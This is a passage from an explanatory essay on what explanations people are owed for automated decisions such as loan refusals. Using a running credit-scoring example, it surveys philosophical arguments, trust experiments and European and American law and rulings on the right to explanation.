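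If the applicant's postcode influenced her estimate without appearing in the text, neither the rules nor the trace would reliably reveal it. The best way to find out is to change the postcode and run the model again. If the estimates average 14 per cent over 30 runs with her real postcode and 9 per cent over 30 runs with another, the postcode mattered, whatever the chain of thought contains. The tester needs access to the learned function but doesn't need to be able to read it, and Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation with several such experiments at only one or two dollars. However, somebody has to think of testing the postcode first. A chain of thought, or a look at the network's internal activity, can help suggest what to test even when it isn't reliable enough to establish what influenced the estimate.

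A true explanation may still reveal a poor reason, as with the credit model that favoured well-dressed borrowers. If the explanation from the bank's language model accurately showed that the model had raised the applicant's risk because piano tuners have irregular incomes, she could reply that she has had the same contract with a concert hall for years.

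## What is owed to the person a decision affects?

The piano tuner could mention her contract with the concert hall only because she had learned that her income counted against her. If the bank had sent her only the figure of 14 per cent, she would not have known that the contract was relevant. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) points out that people use "explain" in two senses. A cook can explain how to bake a cake by giving the recipe, without mentioning any particular cake. But someone who asks for an explanation of a decision usually wants the reasons for that outcome.

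### Four uses for a reason

The applicant might want reasons so that she can find an error, contest the decision, get a different answer next time, or see whether the bank treated her as it should. She needs different information for each purpose.

Suppose a lender refuses a woman a loan because a credit bureau has put another woman's default in her file. The model's training objective may be sensible and its learned function accurate, so studying either would not reveal the mistake. She would find it by reading the file, without needing to know how the model weighed the default, although she would know where to look if the lender's letter gave the default as the main reason for the refusal.

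To contest the bank's decision, an applicant has to argue that the bank counted something it shouldn't have or overlooked something it should have counted. A list of everything the model uses would give her too much to argue about, since even the home-equity data had 23 predictors. Knowing the main factors in her own case would narrow down what to contest. Knowing the training objective would help her make a different complaint, for example that the bank predicts late payment when it promised to consider what people can afford.

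If she wants a loan next year, she needs to know what would change the result, and that depends on the learned function. Suppose the bank uses logistic regression. A probability of 14 per cent corresponds to a total z of about −1.82, and the 10 per cent limit to about −2.20, so she has to lower z by about 0.38. If the weight on the share of her credit limit that she uses is 1.5, she could do this by cutting her use from 60 to 34 per cent. If each missed payment in the past year adds 0.4, she could instead wait until one of them is more than a year old. Researchers call such statements counterfactual explanations. The bank could produce them even for a network that nobody can read, just as it could test the effect of her postcode.

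The bank's reasons for refusing her are least useful for finding out whether it treated her fairly. She might learn that it refused her because of her short credit history and never discover that it lends to men whose histories are just as short. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) mention that regulators investigated Apple Card after people complained that its algorithm gave men higher credit limits than women. An investigator can examine such a complaint by comparing many customers, or by running the function on pairs of applicants who differ only in sex.

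### A rule that makes no sense

A person affected by a decision may be able to read the function that produced it and still be unsure whether she has anything to complain about. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) separate two problems that people often treat as one. A model is inscrutable if people can't understand its rules even when they can inspect it. It is nonintuitive if they can understand the rules but can't see why the statistical relationships behind them should hold.

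Suppose the bank replaces its network with a short scoring table, and one line raises the risk score of anyone who fills in the form between two and four in the morning. The piano tuner filled hers in at three, after a late concert. She understands the rule, but she can't tell whether it identifies people kept awake by debt, identifies people who work at night, or reflects a coincidence in the bank's data.

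Selbst and Barocas argue that a description of a model usually helps people judge it only because they can apply their intuition to what it describes. People who learn that a lender counts missed payments, or race, already have a sense of whether that is fair. But people use machine learning partly because it can find real patterns nobody would have imagined, and intuition doesn't help in judging those. So Selbst and Barocas want decision-makers to record why the rules are as they are, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. They think evidence of a careful process can sometimes justify a rule that nobody can judge by looking at it.

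For the rule about night-time forms, the record might show that the bank tested the pattern on two separate years of loans, found that it affected night-shift workers most, and kept it because the estimates got worse without it. The applicant could dispute that choice, but she would have a much stronger complaint if the record showed that nobody had asked who fills in forms at night. In both cases, she needs to know much more about the training procedure than its objective.

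Cobbe and colleagues would extend these records to the whole process, from the decision to commission a system to its effects on people and any later investigation. They suspect that organisations often fail to keep such records because it doesn't occur to anyone that they will matter. They also question why the public should have to understand and evaluate models they often have little choice about. On this view, the main reader of the bank's records would be a regulator or an auditor.

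A carefully documented choice can still be a mistake. The makers of the hospital algorithm would have been wrong to predict cost even if they had documented their reasons. Selbst and Barocas claim only that documentation can sometimes justify a model, which seems about right.

### Speaking up for yourself

In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT, a model that rated teachers and helped officials decide whom to fire. The model was complex and its details were secret. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked officials how they could justify judging people by a measure they couldn't explain. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) begins *The Right to Explanation* with this case and with Josef K., the hero of Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and execute without telling him the charge.

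Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to an explanation because they need one for what she calls informed self-advocacy. This includes having a say in the rules, planning one's conduct around them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. She thinks the need is strong enough to justify a right when an institution has power over people who can't reasonably avoid it. A bank can be such an institution, because many people need credit to carry out their plans. But a right also must not place too great a burden on anyone, and this limits what she asks for.

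Vredenburgh asks for two kinds of explanation. In a rule-based normative explanation, the bank would state the relevant rules and the main reasons for having them or for applying them as it did. In a rule-based causal explanation, it would state the rules and describe what generally leads borrowers to repay, such as keeping their debts low relative to their income. This second kind describes borrowers in general, rather than telling the applicant which inputs to change. Vredenburgh prefers it to a list of inputs partly because it discourages gaming. An applicant who knew only that the model counts card balances might move her debt to a lender that doesn't report to the credit bureau. Her score would improve, but she would be no better able to repay.

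Neither kind includes the reasons behind a particular decision, and Vredenburgh thinks people don't usually need those reasons. Her main example is an algorithm that the Australian government used to find people it had overpaid in benefits. The algorithm spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in half the year and nothing in the other half would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including when she had no work and properly claimed benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people with seasonal jobs could challenge their debt notices without a detailed explanation of their own case.

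She also argues that a single decision rarely reveals discrimination, because the motives behind it are hard to see. Statistical patterns are better evidence, and decision-makers should have to justify themselves when a troubling pattern appears. She would also give people free access to experts, who could explain the rules, help with appeals and notice when many clients had the same problem.

This supports part of the claim that knowing the rules is enough, though Vredenburgh has particular rules in mind. She wants what Creel calls functional transparency, which in the bank's case means an understandable description of the learned function. The training objective and a promise to lend responsibly would not be enough. For complex models, she relies partly on simpler models that imitate them, such as those LIME produces. In *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, Babic and Cohen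 (2023) call such explanations "fool's gold".

The Australian case is also unusually favourable to Vredenburgh's argument. The rule was one line of arithmetic, and it went wrong for a class of people who could easily tell that they belonged to it. In the bank's case, the credit bureau had mixed up two women's files, which no general description of the bank's rules would mention.

Vredenburgh thinks the right to explanation forbids opaque methods that leave people unable to learn how to meet a system's rules, if the stakes are high and the system imposes harms or distributes things people are entitled to. She is more willing to accept abstract explanations when a system distributes benefits. She also thinks correcting mistakes in loan applications matters more, and calls for more personal explanations, in a society where poorer people depend on credit for opportunities such as education. American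 law already requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal. So even on Vredenburgh's account, a refused loan applicant has a good claim to more than the general rules.

### The case against a right

In *No right to an explanation* (2025), the philosophers Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue against a right to have automated decisions explained. They consider several versions of the right, including a right to an explanation of one official decision and a right to a higher-level explanation of an entire system. They argue that in most cases such a right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way of getting what people want from it. They also think its defenders demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies in social and natural science, without good reason. They grant that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision,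 but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to justify a right.

The loan applicant could find the other woman's default if the credit bureau had to show her the file. An auditor comparing thousands of applicants would detect discrimination more reliably than applicants reading thousands of letters. If the applicant had missed payments while in hospital, a human review would help her more than an explanation of how the model had weighed them.

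But somebody has to start most of these procedures. According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, society generally expects an explanation when a decision affects someone other than the person who made it, discovering a mistake could do some good, and there is some reason to suspect one. The applicant easily meets the first two conditions, but she may fail the third because the bank has told her too little to make her suspicious.

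Vredenburgh describes the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every employer used a personality test, and every one turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest rating. He had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about 18 months earlier. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and complained to the federal agency that enforces equal treatment at work. Vredenburgh thinks that most people with the same evidence but no lawyer in the family would not have complained. To do so, they would have needed someone to tell them what the test was supposed to measure and why it was relevant to the job.

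A small error rate can also affect many people. Suppose a bank refuses 100,000 applicants a year and 99.5 per cent of the refusals are sound. The other 500 are mistakes, and if nobody can tell in advance which they are, the bank can explain those 500 refusals only by explaining all of them. At $2 a letter, this would cost $200,000. If all 500 people recognised the mistake from the letter, the bank would spend $400 per error found, which seems cheap. If only five did, it would spend $40,000 per error, and might help more people by spending the money on audits. The disagreement with Karlan and Kugelberg therefore depends partly on how often people can use the reasons they receive.

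### A question for the public

Zeynep Pamuk, a political theorist at Oxford, worries that giving people reasons one at a time can make them more dependent on a system. In *Beyond Transparency: Democratizing Algorithmic Governance*, she argues that a counterfactual explanation gives a person more power to get what she wants, but also gives whoever chose it power over her. The bank could tell the applicant to pay off her card or to wait for an old missed payment to drop out of her record. Either would get her the loan, but the bank chooses which one to mention, and she can't check whether it is the better one for her.

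Pamuk's own, more serious example is the algorithms some American authorities use to estimate whether a child is at risk at home. If such a system told parents that they could keep their child by moving house or getting treatment, they would have little choice but to try, even if the advice made no sense to them. By complying, they would also fit the algorithm's pattern better, so it would look more accurate and be harder to reform. Bauer and Gill (2023), who are also concerned about feedback loops, warn in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* that isolated measures to make algorithmic scores transparent can have considerable side effects.

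Pamuk sees a different problem with publishing the technical details. Most people can't interpret them, so power passes to experts, who often work for the companies that build the systems.

She lists five things that a government could justify:

- the decision in one person's case
- the rule that produced it
- the choice of what to optimise
- how, and how well, the builders trained the algorithm to do that
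- the effects on society

Pamuk wants officials to concentrate on the last three and defend them publicly, in terms of values that citizens can dispute. Her best example is the algorithm that the British government used to assign A-level grades, which decide university places, after the pandemic forced schools to cancel exams. The algorithm used each school's past results and the teachers' rankings of their students. Almost 40 per cent of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost most. Advice about improving their grades would not have helped them, because there were no exams to take. But once the government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results in line with earlier years, people could connect this choice with the students it had harmed. After protests, the head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil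 servant in the education department resigned, even though, according to Pamuk, the algorithm had broken no law.

She acknowledges that it didn't use machine learning. The case is still good evidence that the public can hold officials accountable by knowing a system's objective, as Weinberger hoped, as long as people also know how the results affected different groups. An objective alone may conceal a lot. "Keep grades in line with past years" sounds harmless, but it could lower the grade of a bright student at a school with poor past results.

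Pamuk is writing about governments, which, unlike a private bank, act in their citizens' name. A regulator could still ask the bank in public why it predicts late payment and why it set the limit at 10 per cent. If the regulator then made the bank count the borrower's benefit as well as its own, the applicant and many others could get loans. But a public hearing on lending policy wouldn't reveal the default wrongly recorded in her file.

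Openness doesn't guarantee such a hearing either. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania published much of the data and the methods behind its child-welfare algorithm and paid for outside evaluations. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the algorithm treats Black families and poor families fairly. Pamuk objects that county officials have never defended the trade-offs in a public forum that reached the families most affected.

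### What makes people trust a system

Explanations can also affect how people feel about a decision, and this may have little to do with whether the decision was right. A professor named Nass once adjusted his students' marks to offset differences between strict and lenient graders, and emailed the class a full explanation of his algorithm. According to The Living Library, he then received more complaints, some angrier than before. René Kizilcec, a student in the class, later ran an experiment to find out how much explanation helps.

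In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec describes an experiment in an online course where students graded each other's essays and an algorithm adjusted the grades. WARC, a marketing information service, puts the number of students at 103. Some students read a paragraph about the grading process (medium transparency). Others also saw the scores their classmates had given and exactly how the algorithm had adjusted them (high transparency). Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they had read the paragraph without the additional detail. Among students who got the grade they expected, the amount of information made no difference.

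The paragraph described a general procedure, while the additional detail was close to a reasoning trace of one student's grade, so the result may give some support to the view that rules are enough. That support is weak, because there were only 103 students across three levels of transparency and the important comparison involves only the disappointed ones. A disappointed student might also have had good reason to lose trust after seeing the raw scores, for example if the algorithm had lowered a grade that her classmates had agreed on.

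Understanding a system better may not change how much people trust it. In an online experiment, 199 people used different kinds of explanation to learn how an algorithm decided university admissions. Explanations that showed the algorithm's inner workings, and ones that let people try different inputs, improved their understanding but did not affect their trust.

Surveys of the wider public are also mixed. Nussberger and colleagues (2022) found that people like AI systems to be interpretable, especially when the stakes are high and resources are scarce. But when people had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, they prioritized accuracy in those same situations. This is some evidence that the public would accept an opaque model if it were more accurate. However, survey respondents have not just received an unfavorable decision, such as a loan refusal. This may matter, because the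 students in Kizilcec's experiment reacted differently to explanations when the result disappointed them.

None of these studies shows that the people who trusted a system more had better reason to. A paragraph about grading might have reassured Kizilcec's students just as much if the algorithm had been adjusting their grades at random. To give the loan applicant a reason for trust, an explanation must be more likely to come from a bank with a sound model than from a bank with a poor one. Probability theory makes this exact:

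odds that the model is sound, after the letter = odds before × (chance of such a letter if the model is sound ÷ chance if it is not)

If careless banks send the same letter as careful ones, the ratio is 1 and the letter should not change her opinion, however well written it is. An independent auditor who passes 90 per cent of sound models and 10 per cent of poor ones would give a ratio of 9. If she had thought the model had an even chance of being sound, a pass should make her 90 per cent confident that it is, even if the auditor's report contains nothing about her application.

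Pamuk makes a similar point about governments. Officials who publish information they know the public can't evaluate have not shown they are willing to share power, so any trust they gain this way may be misplaced.

A good explanation may also reduce trust. If the bank's letter led the applicant to discover another woman's default in her file, she would rightly have less confidence in the refusal.

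## What do laws and courts accept?

Judges and legislators have set different rules on what people may demand to know about decisions that affect them, depending on whether the decision concerns a murder trial, a university place, a phone contract or a loan. A lawyer defending the bank's opaque model might begin with juries, which can send people to prison without giving reasons.

### A verdict without reasons

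In October 2003, Richard Taxquet went on trial in Liège with seven co-defendants for the murder of a senior Belgian politician and the attempted murder of the politician's partner. The presiding judge put 32 questions to the jury, four of which were about whether Taxquet was guilty of each crime and whether each was premeditated. The jury answered yes to all four, and the court sentenced him to 20 years in prison without telling him which evidence had convinced the jurors.

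In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held that a fair trial does not require jurors to give reasons, but that the accused and the public must be able to understand the verdict. The court said the presiding judge can help make this possible, for example by directing the jurors on the law and the evidence, or by putting precise, unequivocal questions to them so that their answers show what they found. The court also considers whether the accused can appeal.

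The judges found that Belgium had not done enough to help Taxquet understand why the jury convicted him. The indictment named the offences but not the evidence the prosecution could use against him. The jury answered questions about him that were worded the same as those about the other defendants. One asked whether he had carried out the killing or directly cooperated in it, given help without which it could not have happened, or incited it by such means as gifts, promises or threats. He could not tell from a yes which of these the jury believed. He could appeal only on points of law, so no higher court would re-examine the facts. The judges contrasted his trial with that of Maurice Papon, a French wartime official, whose jury had answered 768 questions.

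This helps the bank's lawyer less than she might hope. Taxquet knew the charges and had sat through more than two months of evidence, but the court still found that he could not understand why the jury had convicted him. The bank's refusal is like the answer to one very broad question, whether the applicant's risk is above 10 per cent.

The usual reasons for accepting juries that don't explain their verdicts also don't apply to software. The court recognised that states use juries to involve citizens in the administration of justice. The Irish government, which intervened in the case, argued that secrecy lets jurors speak frankly to one another. A scoring model doesn't involve citizens in the administration of justice, and its output doesn't depend on whether its reasoning is kept secret.

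Some countries now require reasons even from juries. Belgium passed a law after an earlier ruling in Taxquet's favour that requires its assize courts to state the main reasons for a conviction, according to a separate opinion in the case reproduced by the legal database Lexploria. France had told the Strasbourg judges that its assize courts had never had to give reasons, but they have had to since 2012.

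### The right to know the rules in France

French law gives people a direct right to know the rules behind official algorithms. Since the Digital Republic Act of 2016, a public authority that bases an individual decision on an algorithm must tell the person so. If she asks, it must also tell her the rules that define the processing and the main features of how it applied them. A decree of 2017 adds that the authority must state the purpose of the processing in its notice. It also lists what the person can ask for:

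- how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision
- which data it used and where they came from
- the parameters and, where there are any, their weights, as applied to her situation
- the operations it carried out

The authority can still withhold secrets that the law protects.

This works well for a points system. Suppose a town offers nursery places to families with at least 20 points. It gives 10 points if both parents work, 5 if a brother or sister already attends, and 1 for each month on the waiting list. A couple with 17 points would learn that the town had counted their two jobs and seven months of waiting. If they had actually waited 11 months, they could show that they should have had 21 points and a place. The town gives them the reasons for its decision by telling them the rule and their data.

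A learned function is harder to explain in this way. In 2018 the French parliament gave authorities more freedom to make individual decisions by algorithm alone, and a group of senators challenged the law. The Conseil constitutionnel upheld it in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), relying on several safeguards. The person must be able to appeal to the authority, and the algorithm must not use sensitive data such as health or religion. The authority cannot base a decision on the algorithm alone if disclosing how the algorithm works would reveal a protected secret.

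The authority must also control the algorithm, and any changes to it, well enough to explain in detail and in an intelligible form how it applied the algorithm to the person. The Conseil therefore concluded that an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

That rules out a model that keeps adjusting its weights after each case without anyone checking the changes. The implications for a network that stops learning before it is used are less clear. An authority can test and approve such a network, and the network won't change afterwards. But the Conseil described the law as allowing decisions under rules and criteria that the authority has defined in advance, and nobody defines the weights of a neural network. An official would also struggle to explain in detail how 12,601 numbers led to a refusal. The duty to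 explain is therefore probably a greater obstacle to opaque systems than the ban on self-revision.

The Conseil accepted more secrecy in university admissions. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) covers a case in which a students' union sought access to the algorithms universities use to help examine applications. The law let universities withhold them to protect the secrecy of the teachers' deliberations. The Conseil allowed this, partly because refused applicants could ask for the criteria and for the academic reasons behind their own refusal. It added that, once admissions are over, each university must publish its criteria and state how far it used algorithms.

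### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers private companies too. It gives people subject to fully automated decisions with serious effects the right to know the purpose of the processing and to get "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on what information counts as meaningful.

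The case began when a phone operator in Austria refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. The credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had used an automated assessment and found her not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached that result, the company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. Yet the information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good.

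A court in Vienna asked an expert what the company should have disclosed. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the company gave her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The company would also have had to provide a list of scores it had calculated in the same way during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

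The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), holding that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The company could not simply send her a complex formula or describe every step in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It also could not use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell her how much different data about her would have changed the result, but left that decision to the court in Vienna.

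The ruling therefore rejects two of the answers the bank could give its applicant: the printed function and the complete reasoning trace. Stating a rule would also be insufficient if the company had not followed it, because the explanation has to cover what the company actually did. If the Vienna court confirmed that CK's real rating differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had described to her, the company would have to explain the difference.

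The judges based their conclusion on the purpose of the information. The GDPR lets a person give her view of an automated decision and contest it, and she can't do either properly without understanding the reasons for it. She could rarely learn those reasons from the training objective alone.

The judgment does not forbid a bank from using a network that nobody can interpret, since the bank can still give counterfactual explanations of its decisions. But those explanations would not reveal that another woman's default was in the applicant's file. The applicant would have to find that out through her separate right to see the data the bank holds about her.

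Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that it could withhold further details as trade secrets. Austrian law generally let companies refuse access on that ground, but the Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exception. A company that wants to protect a secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much of it, if any, the person may see.

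A lender can't easily avoid these duties by buying its scores from someone else. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that under a 2023 ruling about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but they were still under negotiation as of *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (White & Case, 2026).

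### An explanation right with an uncertain date

The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, contains another right to an explanation, which also covers decisions where a human makes the final choice. Article 86 applies when an organisation relies on the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that has legal effects on a person or affects her to a similar degree. If she considers that the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation to explain clearly what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are on the high-risk list. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

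It is uncertain whether anyone can use this right yet. The Act's provisions were generally set to apply from 2 August 2026, with no separate date for Article 86. But in July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the group that includes credit scoring.

The Omnibus did not amend Article 86, so on a literal reading the right has applied since August 2026. However, the postponed rules include those that determine which systems are high-risk, and the right depends on that category. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so the right cannot apply before then. An applicant could reply that the Act already lists the high-risk uses, and that the legislators would have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to. The applicant's reply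 fits the wording of the Omnibus better, but a court might still accept the bank's argument.

A high-risk system that a company puts into service before the new date will fall under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, warning that a hiring system marketed before December 2027 could stay outside it indefinitely. The bank's model could also stay outside the Act, although applicants would keep their rights under the GDPR.

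### Specific reasons for a refused loan

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons. Regulation B, which sets out the details, requires lenders to give the main reasons and to be specific. It explicitly rules out telling an applicant only that the lender followed its internal standards or policies, or that she failed to reach the qualifying score. If the bank is American, it would break the law by telling the piano tuner only that her estimated risk was above its 10 per cent limit, even though that is the rule it applied.

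The official commentary on Regulation B describes acceptable ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The piano tuner's results might look like this:

| Factor | Average near the pass mark | Piano tuner | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limit used | 40 | 22 | 18 |
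| Length of credit history | 35 | 20 | 15 |
| Missed payments | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Recent applications for credit | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The letter would list her use of credit and her short history as the main reasons. According to the commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant.

The bank doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. Under the commentary, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying how long would be enough. It must also name a factor whose relevance isn't obvious to the applicant, such as the age of her car. If the bank's model had penalised her for filling in the form at three in the morning, and this was a main reason for the refusal, the bank would have to mention the time in its letter but would not have to justify the rule.

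A neural network does not give separate points for each factor, so lenders may use a program such as LIME to estimate which factors mattered most. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, stated in a circular that a lender may not use a complex model if the model prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. A lender that relies on approximate explanations must be able to confirm that they are accurate, which the bureau warned may be impossible with some models. In a second circular, in 2023, the bureau stated that lenders can't just choose the closest reason on its sample form if that isn't the real reason.

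These circulars only give the bureau's interpretation of the law. The bureau can withdraw such documents quickly, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 pieces of guidance at once. But lenders would still have to give specific reasons if the bureau withdrew both circulars, because the Act and Regulation B require it.

A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, would help the woman whose file contained someone else's default. If a lender refuses her because of a credit report, it must name the bureau that supplied the report. It must also tell her that she can get a free copy and dispute any mistakes.

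### Two secret scores

American courts have also had to decide whether the government can use a score when its maker keeps the calculation secret. In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison. The company that made COMPAS would not reveal how it weighted the factors behind the scores.

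In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that using scores with secret weighting in sentencing did not violate Loomis's right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedures. He could check the answers and public records that went into the scores, and a published guide described in general terms what they were based on. But the court held that judges may not rely on the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Sentencing reports must also include warnings that the weighting is secret, that the scores describe groups instead of individuals, and that some researchers have questioned how the scores treat minority offenders.

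Teachers in Houston did better the following year. Their school district rated them partly with EVAAS, a score from the software company SAS that estimated how much each teacher had improved students' test results. A teacher could lose her job over a low score. The teachers knew what the score was meant to measure, but SAS kept its source code secret, and the district did not verify the results. The district would not correct a mistake in one teacher's score promptly, because the correction could change other teachers' scores.

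In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), federal judge Stephen Smith let the teachers take their due process claim to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. He thought SAS was entitled to keep its trade secrets, but that if the district's use of secret scores was unconstitutional, the remedy was to stop that use. He rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims, including the claim that the system was irrational. The district settled before trial and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

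The difference seems to come mainly from the part each score played. In Wisconsin the sentencing judge had to have other reasons, and the state's Supreme Court accepted his assurance that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. In Houston the score could itself be the reason for dismissing a teacher. The stakes don't explain the difference, because Loomis had more to lose than the teachers.

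The Wisconsin court's solution works only if judges can see a high score without being influenced by it, and a written warning may not ensure that. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. Checking the inputs would have let Loomis find someone else's conviction in his record, but not a mistake in the calculation. A cryptographic proof could have ruled out such a mistake without revealing the formula, but neither company had to provide one.

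### Explaining the rule while people are making it

All of these people wanted explanations of decisions already made about them. In *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019), the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg argues that explanations are equally important earlier, when an organisation develops its criteria. In large organisations, some people set the goals, others turn them into criteria, and others apply the criteria to individual cases. They depend on explanations from one another, which an opaque model can interrupt.

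Strandburg compares developing the criteria to rulemaking by government agencies. To issue a regulation, an American agency must usually publish a proposal, consider the public's comments and explain the final version. This lets outsiders point out mistakes and makes it harder for officials to act on reasons they would not defend in public.

She concludes that much of this can still be possible with an opaque model. Its builders can explain what they trained it to predict, which data they used, how they tested it and where they intend people to use it. Her argument is some of the best support in legal scholarship for the idea that knowing how a system was built is valuable even when nobody can follow its decisions.

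But Strandburg also notes that an opaque model makes it harder to judge whether the criteria will work in unusual cases or new situations, and harder for data scientists and experts in the field to work together. A doctor who read that a model lowered the estimated risk of pneumonia patients because they had asthma would object at once. If the same pattern were spread across thousands of weights, she would not see it until someone tested the model on such patients.

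The AI Act will let regulators see some of this explanation. Companies that make high-risk systems will have to document their main design choices and assumptions, including what each system is designed to optimise for, and authorities will be able to ask for the documents. The Omnibus postponed these duties, among others, and they do not entitle a refused applicant to read any of the documents.

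| Law or ruling | Training objective or purpose | General rule | Reasons in the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury trials under *Taxquet* | Does not apply | The judge may explain the law to the jury in open court | Not required if other safeguards make the verdict understandable |
| French public authorities | Purpose | Yes, on request | Yes, on request, including the data and any weights applied to the person |
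| French university admissions | No | The criteria, but not the algorithm | Yes, on request |
| GDPR under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Purpose, on request | The procedure and principles actually applied, but not necessarily the formula | Enough to understand and contest the result |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | The part the system played in the decision | The main elements of the decision |
| AI Act, technical documents | Objective, to the authorities only | The general logic, to the authorities only | No |
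| American credit law | No | No | The main reasons, but not how or why they counted |
| *State v. Loomis* | No | A general description and warnings, but not the weights | The judge's own reasons for the sentence |
| Houston teachers' case | A general description, which did not end the case | The judge did not order SAS to reveal it | The settlement barred dismissals based on scores that teachers could not verify |
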